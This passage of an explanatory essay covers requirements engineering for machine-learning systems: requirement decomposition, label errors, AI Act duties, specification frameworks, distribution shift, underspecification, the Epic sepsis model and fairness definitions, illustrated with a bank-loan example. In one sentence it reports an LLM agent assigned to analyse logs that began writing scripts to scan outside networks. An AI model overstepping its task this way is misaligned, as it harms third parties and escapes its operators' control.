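Car makers have long divided large requirements into smaller ones. One automotive interviewee described a requirement that a vehicle not hit an object more than once in a billion hours. Engineers divide this goal among the parts of the system, and then among smaller parts, until each developer has something specific to build. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees discussed this process, and several said that it still works for ordinary code but is very hard to extend to the machine-learning model.

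The difficulty is greatest for data and annotation, in which people label objects in images. One interviewee could work out roughly how accurate a driving function had to be, but not how precise its annotations had to be. Annotations affect accuracy through training, and no formula connects their precision to the accuracy of the function. An engineer can specify the sharpness of an image exactly, but another interviewee said that the effect of such qualities on a model is "not at all linear". A third warned that small faults may cause complete failure instead of a slight loss of performance.

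The bank's analyst likewise cannot calculate from the 60% target how many past loans the team needs or how accurate the recorded incomes must be. The team can train on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 loans and see how the error rates change, but the results apply only to that kind of model and that loan archive.

Because they cannot write a full specification, car makers define an operational design domain, which describes the road types, weather, light and other conditions in which the system has to work. Developers can compare it with their dataset and collect more images of conditions where the model is weak, such as snow or darkness. The vehicle also has to detect when it has left these conditions, which interviewees found difficult. The bank's equivalent might be "personal loans of up to €20,000 to residents with at least a year of recorded income".

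Such a description does not solve the problem of edge cases, the rare situations in which a mistake may be most serious. Animals seldom appear in road recordings, so developers have to search for them. One interviewee asked how a team would know that it had covered a wide enough variety of children, not just enough of them. Engineers also cannot safely stage dangerous situations on a real road to collect the missing data.

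Redundancy is one partial answer. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases. Engineers can then set a requirement that each detector can realistically meet. But the calculation fails if the detectors share a weakness. For example, fog can blind two cameras at once.

Seven interviewees also discussed traceability. When a vehicle fails to meet a target, engineers struggle to find the responsible module, because a module that works alone may behave strangely when combined with another. They want to record which data trained which model. The bank could do this easily, but a list of 50,000 loans would not show which of them led to the nurse's flag.

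Habibullah and colleagues expect many of these difficulties to occur in other industries. This is plausible for the difficulty of breaking down requirements, which comes from training and opacity rather than anything specific to cars. Edge cases are probably a less severe problem for the bank, since a form has a few dozen fields, far fewer than the millions of pixels in a camera image. The researchers also recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts, so the sample may not be typical of the industry.

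### Label errors and how they spread

A model can be no more consistent than the labels that define its task. The automotive annotators had to mark whether each vehicle was in the same lane as the camera car, and they disagreed about what to mark while the camera car was changing lanes. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) examined what the same interviewees said about data. In Habibullah's summary, the most critical problems were inconsistent manual annotation and missing guidelines for annotators. Companies also had no common measure of how varied a dataset was, so a car maker could not easily tell a data supplier what to deliver.

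Wrong labels are common even in datasets that researchers use to compare models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and human reviewers checked them. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets.

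Errors at about that rate would badly distort the bank's results. Suppose the model in the trial of 1,000 loans flags exactly 60% of defaulters and 10% of good payers. Suppose also that clerks record 3% of the outcomes wrongly, regardless of the flags, for instance by crediting payments to the wrong account. Then 27 good payers appear as defaulters and three defaulters appear as good payers. The records show 124 defaulters, of whom the model flagged about 61, so its measured true positive rate is 49% and it fails the test. Even with 0.5% of outcomes wrong, the measured rate would be 58%. The bank therefore needs a strict requirement for its repayment records, which it can calculate, although it cannot calculate how much the same errors harm the model during training.

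Repayment records probably contain fewer errors than image labels, because accountants check them. Other faults in data can stay hidden for longer. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who were building ML for uses such as health care. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a data problem causes further problems later in a project. The researchers blamed organisations that reward work on models and neglect work on data. The Brazilian project had a mild data cascade. Its data engineer discovered during data preparation that someone had applied business rules inconsistently, and neither the data team nor the product team had known of them.

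### Legal duties without numbers

A bank might look to the law for the quality levels its loan model should meet. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so its Articles 10 and 15 would apply to the model.

Article 10 requires the training, validation and test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, required error-free data without that qualification, a standard hardly any dataset could meet. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies whether catching 60% of defaulters is appropriate. The same rules cover exam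 marking and border control, and no single figure would make sense for all these uses, so the bank has to choose a level and be ready to defend it.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply more detail, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Both articles were originally due to apply to systems like the bank's from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027. Even finished standards are more likely to prescribe how to measure and document accuracy than to set a required level for loans. ISO/IEC 25059, for example, lists qualities but sets no minimum level for them.

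### Frameworks for writing requirements

Habibullah offers a five-step framework for managing NFRs:

1. Select and rank the important qualities.
2. Define each one and choose its scope.
3. Settle conflicts between them.
4. Decide how to measure them.
5. Write each requirement on a template.

The framework deals with scope directly and would have made the Brazilian team discuss its criteria. It does not help much with setting levels. One of its sample requirements is 99.99% accuracy for a model that identifies lanes, but it gives no method for finding out whether a model can reach that figure or whether the car needs it. The evidence for the framework is also thin. Five practitioners gave their opinions in four interviews, but none of them tried it on a project as part of the evaluation. Three of the five came from the car industry, as did the framework's worked example.

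PerSpecML is a more detailed checklist. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) describes it as 60 concerns related to 28 tasks, grouped under system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. For instance, if users need to understand a decision, the team considers the explainability entry. Its creators introduced PerSpecML in *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) and tried it in two case-study projects.

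The best field evidence comes from Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026), who used PerSpecML for six months at a Brazilian security company as part of a larger method called RefineML (*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*). The team built models that detect scam messages and unsafe websites, and the company put them into production. One data scientist said the checklist had revealed early on that response time was as important as accuracy. But several people found the checklist long, and the product owner and scrum master said it needed an experienced facilitator, without whom the finished specification risked becoming a document that nobody reopened.

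RefineML also handles unknown quality levels sensibly. The team and the customer agree on a series of milestones, each with its own measures and acceptance criteria, and release a model once it is useful enough to test in practice. The bank could start with a model that catches 40% of defaulters and decide afterwards whether 60% is worth the cost. The team still could not predict how long each improvement would take, which the business owner called "the only pain" that no method had solved. The study has only 12 respondents and no comparison project. It also cannot separate the effects of PerSpecML, the other practices and the help of the lead author, who worked closely with the team.

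A different approach is to use failures to find what the requirements left out. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this called REAL. It is based on a relation that requirements engineers write as D, S ⊨ R, meaning that a system built to specification S will satisfy the requirements R if the assumptions D about the world hold. A team using REAL searches for realistic conditions in which R fails, groups the failures by cause, and then changes the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements.

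The researchers tried this on a simulated car that had to brake for pedestrians. The original model consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. They tested several remedies:

- A larger model detected objects more accurately but took 7.2 milliseconds per image instead of 5.6. The researchers blamed this delay for late braking, but at 50 km/h the extra time amounts to about two centimetres of travel, so it can hardly be the whole explanation.
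- Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut collisions from 100% to zero in scenarios that had previously failed, in normal weather. These examples were simulated and the original training images were photographs, so some of the gain may come from the model getting used to simulated pictures.
- Further training on only 50 examples made almost no difference.
- Braking gently at 30% confidence, and fully above 85%, cut collisions with children to two in 25 runs without any retraining.

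The researchers also rewrote the requirements to state limits on visibility and response time. This step is useful but open to abuse, because a team can satisfy R by narrowing D. For example, the bank could reach its 60% target by declaring self-employed applicants outside the system's scope. Stakeholders have to judge whether such a change is honest, but the trial did not involve any stakeholders. Bennaceur and colleagues did not compare REAL with another process, so their results show that the repairs can work in a simulator, but not that REAL leads teams to better repairs.

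### Evaluation sets as the specification

Developers of LLM-based products increasingly write the test first and treat it as the requirement. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines such a specification as a set of evaluation data, a list of measures and a threshold for each measure. A version of the system is acceptable if it meets every threshold on those data. For the LLM that drafts the bank's refusal letters, the data might be 300 past refusals. One threshold could be that at most 1% of letters give a reason not in the applicant's file, and another could limit the cost per letter. The definition is precise, but the paper is conceptual and does not test it on a project.

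*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 practitioners who build agents, programs in which an LLM chooses and uses tools on a person's behalf. Most of their teams start with a vague need, build a version, observe what it does and revise the requirements. One practitioner's agent, instructed to act as an analyst of computer logs, began writing scripts to scan outside networks, which nobody had thought to forbid. Another team added a requirement against unfounded confidence after reviewing failed cases. By the end of the cycle, the requirements have largely become evaluation criteria.

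Requirements are also hard to separate from the instructions that developers write for an LLM. "Give only reasons found in the applicant's file" is both a requirement for the bank's letters and part of the program that produces them. Some of the practitioners treated such instructions as requirements, and others treated them as technical details. If the bank has no separate record of what it wants, a developer who rewords the instruction to fix one letter may change the requirement without anyone approving it.

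When Cannavale and colleagues showed their findings to some participants, they heard that complying with laws such as the AI Act can also block or change a requirement before a team has evaluated anything. Specifying requirements upfront can still work. One participant on a small, well-defined project wrote a simple specification at the start that proved nearly right. The study describes how teams work but does not measure whether teams that write evaluation sets build better products.

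An evaluation set gives the bank a testable statement, provided that it has enough cases to check a 1% limit. The bank still has to choose the thresholds, and it may be tempted to set them at whatever the current version achieves. The choice of cases matters as much as the thresholds. One practitioner said that an LLM often generates the test set. Such a set may omit the kinds of cases that the model under test handles badly. People also overlook cases. If all 300 of the bank's cases concern single applicants, the system can pass every threshold and still write to a couple who applied jointly, revealing one partner's secret debts to the other.

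## Accuracy when the data change

The bank's accuracy targets apply to future applicants, but the bank can only test its model on past ones. If the two populations differ, a model that passed every test can miss its targets in use, even though nobody has changed it. Engineers call this difference a distribution shift. Payroll software largely avoids this problem, because a rule for a 5% pension contribution gives the right answer for any salary.

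### What a test score guarantees

Let x stand for a completed application form and y for the outcome, which is default or repayment. A distribution assigns a probability to every combination of x and y. Call the distribution behind the training and test records P, and the distribution of next year's applicants Q. The expected error of a model f under P is the probability that f gets a randomly drawn case wrong:

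err_P(f) = Pr(f(x) ≠ y), where (x, y) comes from P

The expected error in use, err_Q(f), is defined the same way, with Q in place of P. The bank needs to know err_Q, but its test set measures err_P. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, bounds the gap between the measured error and err_P. If the bank tests on 5,000 independently drawn loans that the model has never seen, the measured error will fall within 1.9 percentage points of err_P at least 95% of the time. A larger test set narrows that margin, but the calculation does not involve Q, so more of the same test data cannot give any assurance about err_Q.

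To relate the two errors, the bank needs to know how far apart P and Q are. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) gives the classical guarantee that the two accuracies differ by no more than a distance between the distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

Take a version of the bank's model that is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones. "Accuracy" here has its strict sense. Past applicants were 90% salaried. Then the bank advertises to small businesses, and the mix becomes half and half:

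- Before: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%
- After: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The model treats each kind of applicant as it did before, yet its error rate has more than doubled. The total variation distance is 0.4 because the share of self-employed applicants rose by 40 percentage points. The classical bound therefore guarantees only an accuracy of at least 52.5%, which is of little use to the bank.

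A shift can also exist on the first day of use. The archive holds only loans the bank granted, while the model has to score everyone who applies.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Engineers distinguish shifts by which probabilities change. P(x) is the distribution of incoming forms, P(y) is the base rate of default, and P(y given x) is the chance that an applicant with a particular form will default.

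| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | More self-employed people apply, but each kind of applicant is as risky as before |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Defaults fall from 10% to 5%, but defaulters as a group fill in the same kinds of forms as before, and so do good payers |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Possibly P(x) | A recession makes people with the same forms more likely to default |

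The categories overlap more than the table suggests, because a label shift normally changes P(y given x) too. For example, suppose a combination of income and debts is three times as common among defaulters as among good payers. At a base rate of 10%, an applicant with that combination has a 25% chance of defaulting. At a base rate of 5%, the chance is about 14%. This is a label shift because the change in the base rate fully accounts for the change in risk.

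The advertising campaign caused a covariate shift, which the bank could have detected by counting self-employed applicants. A recession can reduce accuracy just as much without changing the application forms. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 900 of them salaried, and that their forms look just like last year's, when the model was right about 925 of 1,000 applicants. This year, 100 salaried applicants whom the model did not flag lose their jobs and default, although people with identical forms repaid a year earlier. The model is now right about 825 applicants, so accuracy has again fallen to 82.5%. The bank could not detect this change by analysing the forms, the scores or the number of flags, because they are all the same as last year.

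Real recessions usually also change the data on the forms, for instance by lowering incomes. That change might prompt the bank to investigate, but the bank could not tell from it how much the risk at a given income had changed.

Such changes are harder to anticipate when a model is opaque. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) discusses a model that recognises COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. If the virus mutated and the typical symptoms changed, doctors could predict that the model would become less accurate only if they knew which symptoms it relied on.

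### Cues that stop working

Some accuracy losses are far larger than a change in the mix of applicants would cause. One cause is that a model can learn to rely on any cue that predicts the outcome in the training data, whether or not that cue will keep predicting it.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) isolates this effect in a small experiment. Each object has a shape, which determines its label, and a colour, which tends to match the label. The researchers varied how often colour matched the label during training, then reversed the relation for the test. When colour matched in 98% of training cases, an ordinarily trained model reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training data but 14% on the reversed data. A model restricted to shape scored about 85% on both. Training favoured colour because it predicted the training labels better than shape did. Few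 real cues reverse so completely, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how large the losses are in practice.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin cancer that came to rely on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative because they reflected the doctors' judgement, but they would be missing if a clinic used the model before a doctor had examined the patient.

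The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose its clerks used to ask for a second payslip only when an application worried them. The number of attached documents would then predict default, and the model would use it. If a new web form later required two payslips from everyone, the model would score every applicant as if their application had worried a clerk.

Models pick up unreliable features even when the reliable ones are enough for the task. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied simple linear models on tasks easy enough that training should find the reliable features. The models still relied partly on the unreliable ones, which the researchers traced to geometric and statistical imbalances that these features create in the training data.

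Newer systems have the same problem. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested methods that learn to recognise a new type of sound from one or five examples. The more often the researchers put the background noise of one class behind sounds from another, the further accuracy fell. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other cues that models have been found to use, including image textures, rare words and doctors' rules of thumb. It also notes that average accuracy can stay high while a model fails badly on the subgroup for which the cue is wrong. A change in the mix of applicants can therefore cause the bank's system to violate its fairness requirement as well as its accuracy requirement.

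### Models with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues found that models from a single training program can have different weaknesses. They call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere. A cue that improves the test score would not explain these differences, because models trained on the same data should then end up with the same weakness.

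Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. At the start, when nearly everyone can still catch it, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A β of 1.25 with a D of 1 gives growth of 0.25 per day, and so does a β of 0.30 with a D of 20, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 2% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 53% in the second.

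Because neural networks have millions of parameters, far more combinations of values can fit the data equally well. To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system repeatedly and changed only arbitrary details, usually the random seed, a number that determines the parameters' starting values, among other things. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal test scores, then ran "stress tests" on them with altered or unfamiliar data.

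| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% right on average, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% right, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% right | Correlation of the models' choices with the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
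| Predicting kidney injury in hospital | 15 | 34.6 to 36.6 on a precision-recall score | Lower and more scattered scores when researchers shifted the time of day and removed some laboratory tests |
| Predicting eye pressure from genes | 1,000 | Similar errors on British patients | Widely varying errors on "non-British" patients, barely related to the British results |

The genetic models were linear, so underspecification does not require a neural network. They differed in which of several nearly interchangeable gene variants they used. Similarly, if income and rent rise together in the bank's archive, one model may rely mainly on income and another on rent, and both may get the same test score. Their predictions will differ once rents rise and incomes do not.

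The size of the effect varies. In the photograph experiment, pixelation lowered the 50 models' accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, and the loss varied only slightly with the seed. In a further experiment on skin conditions, chance could explain most of the variation between models across skin types. D'Amour and colleagues argue that their experiments underestimate the problem, because developers make many arbitrary choices besides the seed. That is plausible, but the experiments are better evidence that equally good models can differ than they are that underspecification causes most failures.

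The kidney experiment also suggests a remedy. The models had been using the time of day at which hospitals ran tests, which depends on staff routines as well as on patients' health. In a preliminary trial, a model trained without the timestamps achieved the same test score, so developers could have required that predictions not depend on the time of day without lowering measured accuracy.

### A sepsis model in American hospitals

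The best-documented field case is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

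Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis receives a higher score than a patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Part of the gap came from a change in what the researchers measured rather than from distribution shift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on a different definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Like the ink marks, these orders reflect a doctor's existing suspicion, so they are useless for alerting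 a doctor who has not yet noticed a problem.

In outside evaluations at other hospitals, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83 (good), according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tracked its performance over 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. For each health system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

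| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold needed | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The original version, run silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, so the new one is clearly better. Local adjustment may be part of the reason, but Epic also changed the type of model and addressed problems with the predictors and the outcome definition, and the study cannot separate these effects. Even with a locally adjusted model, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. If the bank takes its loan model to a subsidiary, it should expect to set the threshold again.

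These accuracy figures may also be too high. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. They also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the patients became ill in the first hour, before a blood count was available. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

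### Benchmarks built from real shifts

Studying a single product cannot show how models in general cope with new data. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which the shift comes from real circumstances, such as a new hospital or a later year. They describe data as a mixture of domains, like the bank's mixture of salaried and self-employed applicants. In some datasets only the proportions of the domains change, while in others the test cases come from domains absent from training.

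| Task | Score on familiar data | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in photographs from new cameras (F1 score) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use in later satellite images, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing computer code in new projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 92.2% on average | 56.0% for the worst-served group |

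The last row compares an average with the worst group, so it shows a weakness that would exist even if the data never changed. Fair comparisons are difficult in general because the new data may be harder to predict. The loan model's fall from 92.5% to 82.5% may partly reflect that self-employed people's incomes are hard to predict, in which case even a model trained entirely on the new mix would score below 92.5%. To separate this effect from that of the change in data, Koh and colleagues trained some models on a mixture of old and new data and tested them on the new data. These models did much better, so the new data were not simply harder.

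The benchmark cannot show how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets that had them. They also examined several real shifts that did little harm, including restaurant and shop reviews from new users and road scenes from new places, and left those out. They tried three training methods of the time that aim to make models robust to new domains, but on most datasets none clearly beat ordinary training. The main exception was the toxic comments dataset, where the best method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56% to 70%.

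*Wild-Time* (2022) added seven datasets that change over time, which is closer to the bank's situation. The scores from this early work are out of date because the models were small by today's standards. Pretraining on much larger datasets already helped in 2020. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the standard image model got 19.7% of the heavily pixelated photographs right, and one that had first learned from 300 million pictures got 55.5%. Retraining the second model with different seeds still changed its results on altered photographs far more than its ordinary test score.

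LLMs raise a further difficulty. The bank has never seen the training data of the LLM that drafts its refusal letters, so it cannot tell which letters resemble that data. It can only compare its own evaluation cases with the letters it needs.

### Does a better test score still help?

Miller and colleagues found strong evidence that test scores are still a useful guide to new conditions. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled the axes, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard photograph benchmark, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. Accuracy was lower on the new photographs, but the models that had done best on the old ones still did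 best.

The pattern failed on the tumour images, where models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (equivalent to guessing) to 95% accuracy at a new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The pattern also failed for some artificial distortions, and it was much weaker for wildlife models without pretraining.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models that do better on familiar data can do worse on shifted data when training labels contain errors and the inputs include many irrelevant features. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, and those features then cause errors on shifted data. Loan archives have both problems, since clerks record some outcomes wrongly and application forms include details unrelated to repayment.

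The straight lines are compatible with underspecification because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied greatly, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were almost equally accurate. A bank choosing between models with 70% and 90% accuracy should normally expect the second to do better next year as well. But if its candidates score 92.4% and 92.5%, the test results are almost no help in predicting which will be more accurate after a shift.

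Most of the evidence comes from images, so its relevance to loan forms is uncertain. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to tabular data, the type a bank has. It uses the F1 score because accuracy can hide failures when one outcome is rare, as default is. The bank would still need to test several models on outcomes from the new conditions before it could draw a line.

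### Monitoring inputs and waiting for outcomes

The easiest way to look for a shift is to compare this month's forms with the training data. The bank can track the share of self-employed applicants, the spread of incomes, the number of blank fields and the proportion of applicants flagged. In an ordinary month with 1,000 applicants, about 100 will be self-employed. The number will usually vary by chance between 80 and 120, so the bank would need to look for another explanation if it counted 500.

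Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 European practitioners who had put models into use. One described an alert for when a system automatically approved fewer insurance claims, which might indicate fraud. Two others tested models before release on data that shifted from week to week. One of them started with a few popular regions, then expanded the tests to a whole country and later a continent. The practitioners did not trust automatic alerts alone, and people still compared current predictions with those of earlier weeks.

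Input monitoring misses changes like the recession, and it also produces false alarms. If the bank tests 30 fields each month and sets each test to a 5% false alarm rate, it will average 1.5 false alarms a month when nothing has changed. Many real changes are also harmless, such as an increase in applicants whom the model handles well.

Some obstacles are organisational. One practitioner in the study by Shome and colleagues worked with client data too sensitive to store and so had to rely on signals such as user feedback. Another described a change to a database query that the developers had not mentioned to the operations team. Nothing crashed, but the query now fed the model wrong data, even though the world had not changed. The mistake could have cost "close to millions of euros".

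To measure accuracy itself, the bank needs to know which borrowers repaid. On a three-year loan, it may not know for three years whether a borrower repaid in full. It can use an earlier sign, such as a missed payment in the first six months, as long as this still predicts default. If the government grants payment holidays during a recession, missed payments may disappear while later defaults do not. The bank also has outcomes only for people who received loans.

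### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Several methods try to estimate current accuracy from the new forms alone. Each must assume that something about the relation between forms and outcomes has stayed the same.

Reweighting assumes that P(y given x) has not changed. The bank weights its old accuracy for each kind of applicant by the new mix of applicants, which gives the correct 82.5% after the advertising campaign. In the recession the mix is unchanged, so reweighting still gives 92.5%, although the true accuracy is 82.5%.

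Another method assumes a pure label shift, in which the model's true and false positive rates remain at 60% and 10%. If a share b of applicants will default, the model should flag 60% of b and 10% of the rest. Suppose it flags 12.5% of this month's applicants:

0.60 × b + 0.10 × (1 − b) = 0.125, so b = 0.05

The bank can then infer, years before the loans end, that the base rate has fallen to 5%. But the calculation would also give 5% if the same drop in flags occurred because more people with high incomes applied, or because a software error had deleted applicants' debts from the data.

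Other methods measure how the model's confidence related to its accuracy on old data and assume that the relation still holds. This assumption fails when a model relies on a broken cue, because the model stays confident while being wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared current estimation methods and found that they failed on datasets with a strong spurious link between groups and labels. The researchers then tested five of the methods on groups without such a link, and the failure disappeared. The estimates ranked performance fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 (1 is a perfect ranking). The methods are therefore unreliable when the data contain a strong spurious link, which is one of the situations where a developer most needs a warning.

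No method of estimating accuracy without outcomes can avoid this problem entirely. In the recession example, this year's forms and scores are identical to last year's, so any calculation based only on them must give the same answer for both years, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them. Such an estimate can help the bank decide where to investigate, but it cannot establish that the system still meets the accuracy requirement.

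### Retraining and abstaining

The bank can retrain the model once it has outcomes for loans made under the new conditions. After the advertising campaign, loans to self-employed people would give the model more examples of the applicants it handles worst. After a recession, choosing training data is harder, because old loans reflect a relation that no longer holds, while recent loans are few and mostly unfinished. The bank might give recent loans more weight, but if the recession ends before those loans finish, the new model will be out of date as well. Retraining can also introduce errors that the old model did not make.

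The model's flags affect which loan outcomes the bank sees, so the bank must choose carefully which loans it retrains on. One of Shome and colleagues' interviewees dealt with this problem by marking a portion of internet traffic that no model had influenced and retraining only on that. The bank could do the equivalent by lending to a small random sample of flagged applicants. This would be expensive because, at the 40% precision measured in the bank's trial, about 40 of every 100 such loans would end in default.

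While the bank waits for outcomes, it can let the model abstain, which means passing an application to a loan officer without a prediction. If the model abstained on all self-employed applicants after the campaign, its accuracy on the rest would return to 95%, but officers would have to assess half of all applications unaided. The system as a whole would improve only if the officers were right about those applications more often than the model's 70%.

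A more selective approach is to train several models with different seeds and abstain when they disagree. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of otherwise identically trained models disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. Disagreement can reveal unfamiliar cases, but it would not help with the recession, because the forms look familiar and all the models learned from the same years of steady employment. A loan officer who reads about factory closures may notice the danger before any monitor detects it.

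## Fairness: conflicting definitions and biased data

A change in the mix of applicants can make the bank's system unfair as well as inaccurate, but the bank first has to define "unfair". Its requirement is that, among applicants who would repay, the shares of men and women flagged differ by at most two percentage points. Other definitions are just as reasonable, and usually no model can satisfy all of them. The bank also has to judge fairness using the same kind of records that trained the model, and those records may not reveal the unfairness.

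### Four definitions

Suppose the bank launches a riskier loan, on which 20% of women and 40% of men default. A thousand women and a thousand men apply, and the model flags 200 of the women and 400 of the men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Defaulted, not flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Repaid, flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Repaid, not flagged | 720 | 440 |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. This model fails because it flags 20% of women and 40% of men. But a model that flagged every defaulter and nobody else would fail by the same margin. Hardt, Price and Srebro raised this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They also noted that a lender could meet the definition carelessly, for example by flagging the riskiest 30% of men and a random 30% of women.

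American employment law has a looser version, the four-fifths rule. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the bank refused everyone it flagged, it would approve 80% of women and 60% of men, a ratio of 75%, which is below the threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the choice between a ratio and a difference can change whether a model counts as fair. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the women who would repay and 3% of the men who would, it would meet the bank's two-point limit, although it would wrongly flag these men at three times the rate.

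Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The model catches 60% of defaulters in both groups, but it wrongly flags 80 of the 800 women who repay (10%) and 160 of the 600 men who repay (26.7%), so it does not satisfy equalised odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which compares the groups only among people with the favourable outcome, here repayment. The bank's own requirement is a version of equal opportunity with a two-point tolerance.

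Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires a flag to be right equally often in each group. The model meets this definition because 60% of flagged women and 60% of flagged men default. A loan officer can therefore assume the same risk of default whether a flagged applicant is a woman or a man.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork and colleagues, proposes that a system should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. For a loan, a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 measures how much applicants x and y differ in ways that matter for the decision. The system is fair if the statistical distance between M(x) and M(y), the distributions of outcomes for x and y, never exceeds d(x, y). If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most five percentage points.

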